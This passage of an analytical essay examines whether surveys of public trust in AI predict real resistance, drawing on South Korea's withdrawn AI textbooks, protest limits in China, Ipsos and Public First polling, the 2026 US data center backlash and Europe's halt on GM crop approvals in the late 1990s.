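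South Korea is the opposite case. Its people are unusually relaxed and enthusiastic about AI in general, but they still objected to AI textbooks in schools. The government introduced the textbooks in March 2025 despite a petition against the plan with more than 50,000 signatures. Parents and teachers complained about screen time, children's data and a rushed launch, and five months after the launch the National Assembly stripped the textbooks of their official status. The change of president in June also contributed, since the new president had promised to change the policy.

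In China, a lack of protest is weak evidence of what people think. Organizers need police permission to demonstrate and are unlikely to get it for a protest against a national priority such as AI. Resistance therefore takes smaller forms. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan petitioned the authorities over driverless taxis that were taking its drivers' customers, and Chinese illustrators have sued a social media company for training AI on their pictures. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor has recorded thousands of protests since 2022, mostly about unpaid wages and unfinished homes, so people take risks when enough money is at stake. If AI caused mass layoffs, protests might follow even though most Chinese respondents tell pollsters they trust the technology.

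### Weighing AI against the environment

Many complaints about data centers concern water and energy, so asking people to weigh AI's benefits against its environmental impact might predict resistance better than asking about trust. When Ipsos asked such a question in 2026, an average of 49% across 32 countries agreed that the potential benefits of AI for society outweigh the environmental costs.

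The introduction to the Ipsos report misstates this result. It says at least two in three people agree in every market, but only 34% agreed in the United States and 26% in Canada. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a summary on the company's website, correctly gives the average as 49%, with 39% disagreeing. Agreement does reach two in three in a few countries, including China (77%), India (71%) and Thailand (69%), according to Ipsos (2026). Anyone who relied on the introduction would report about twice the true level of American agreement, and might conclude that data centers face little opposition anywhere.

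Even the correct figures don't predict which of the two most skeptical countries had more backlash. Canadians were less likely than Americans to agree that the benefits outweigh the costs, but Public First found Americans the least supportive of new data centers, and the wave of local ballots was in the United States. People can disagree with the statement because they see few benefits or because they see high costs. A Canadian who thinks AI is useless would disagree even if she believed it used hardly any water. The statement is also about society as a whole, while the people who fight data centers are mostly defending one place.

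### When an attitude becomes action

Most people who dislike something never do anything about it. The number who might act depends on how many are opposed and how much they care:

share ready to act = share opposed × share of opponents who care enough to act

Suppose 60% of people in one country oppose data centers, but only 5% of those opponents would go to a meeting about them. In another country, 30% oppose them and 20% of those opponents would go. Meetings would then draw 3% of the population in the first country and 6% in the second, even though opposition is half as common in the second.

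Trust surveys measure only the first part. The second depends partly on salience, or how much the issue matters to people. In Public First's June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That is high for a technology few people thought about in 2021. But choosing AI from a list takes little effort, and a concern about the next five years may not affect what people do this year.

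What people fear also matters. Common fears in the poll were lost jobs, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over AI, all of which are hard to act on locally. A Canadian who fears that AI will take control has no nearby decision to influence, but one who opposes a local data center can speak at a public hearing on its permit. This may be why resistance has concentrated on data centers even though people's worst fears are about something else.

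Most Americans who oppose a local data center oppose it strongly. In the Annenberg survey, 44% were strongly opposed and only 16% somewhat opposed. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who didn't support one how large a tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. Since nobody is offering that much, people may name a huge sum to make a point, but even that suggests they would be hard to win over.

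Data centers came to matter more to Americans during 2026. In January, 28% opposed having one within three miles of their home, and by October half did, according to Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). They had also gone from slightly favoring candidates who supported data center construction to opposing them. Meanwhile, the share of Americans mainly concerned about AI rose by only 2 points between Pew's surveys of June 2025 and June 2026. Tracking opposition to data centers would have given forecasters ten months' warning of a backlash that they would have missed by tracking only general concern about AI.

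### A test from history

European resistance to genetically modified (GM) food is a test case with a known outcome. The 1996 Eurobarometer survey measured attitudes to GM food in all 15 EU countries. The EU approved a GM crop in October 1998 and then no more until 2004. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until stricter rules were in place.

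The 1996 survey predicted popular resistance well in at least one country. Austrians were among the least supportive of GM food, and in April 1997 more than 1.2 million of them, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering. Their government banned a GM maize the same year. The survey predicted joint action by governments less well. In June 1999 Austria and Sweden, with two of the most skeptical publics, signed the same declaration as Spain and the Netherlands, where support for GM food was among the highest. That declaration was milder than the one the five countries signed.

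Events after the survey also mattered. American GM soybeans first arrived in late 1996, months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. Europeans were losing confidence in officials who told them food was safe. By the next survey, in late 1999, support for GM food had fallen in most countries, but the halt had already begun, so that survey could not have predicted it.

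The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Every new GM crop needed EU approval, so a minority of governments could stop them all, whereas a company can usually release a chatbot without prior approval. European shoppers also saw little benefit in GM food, and supermarkets could remove it without annoying them, but AI already has many regular users who would notice if it disappeared. Data centers are a closer match because each one needs permits and offers most of its neighbors very little, and a town that refuses one can still use chatbots that run elsewhere.
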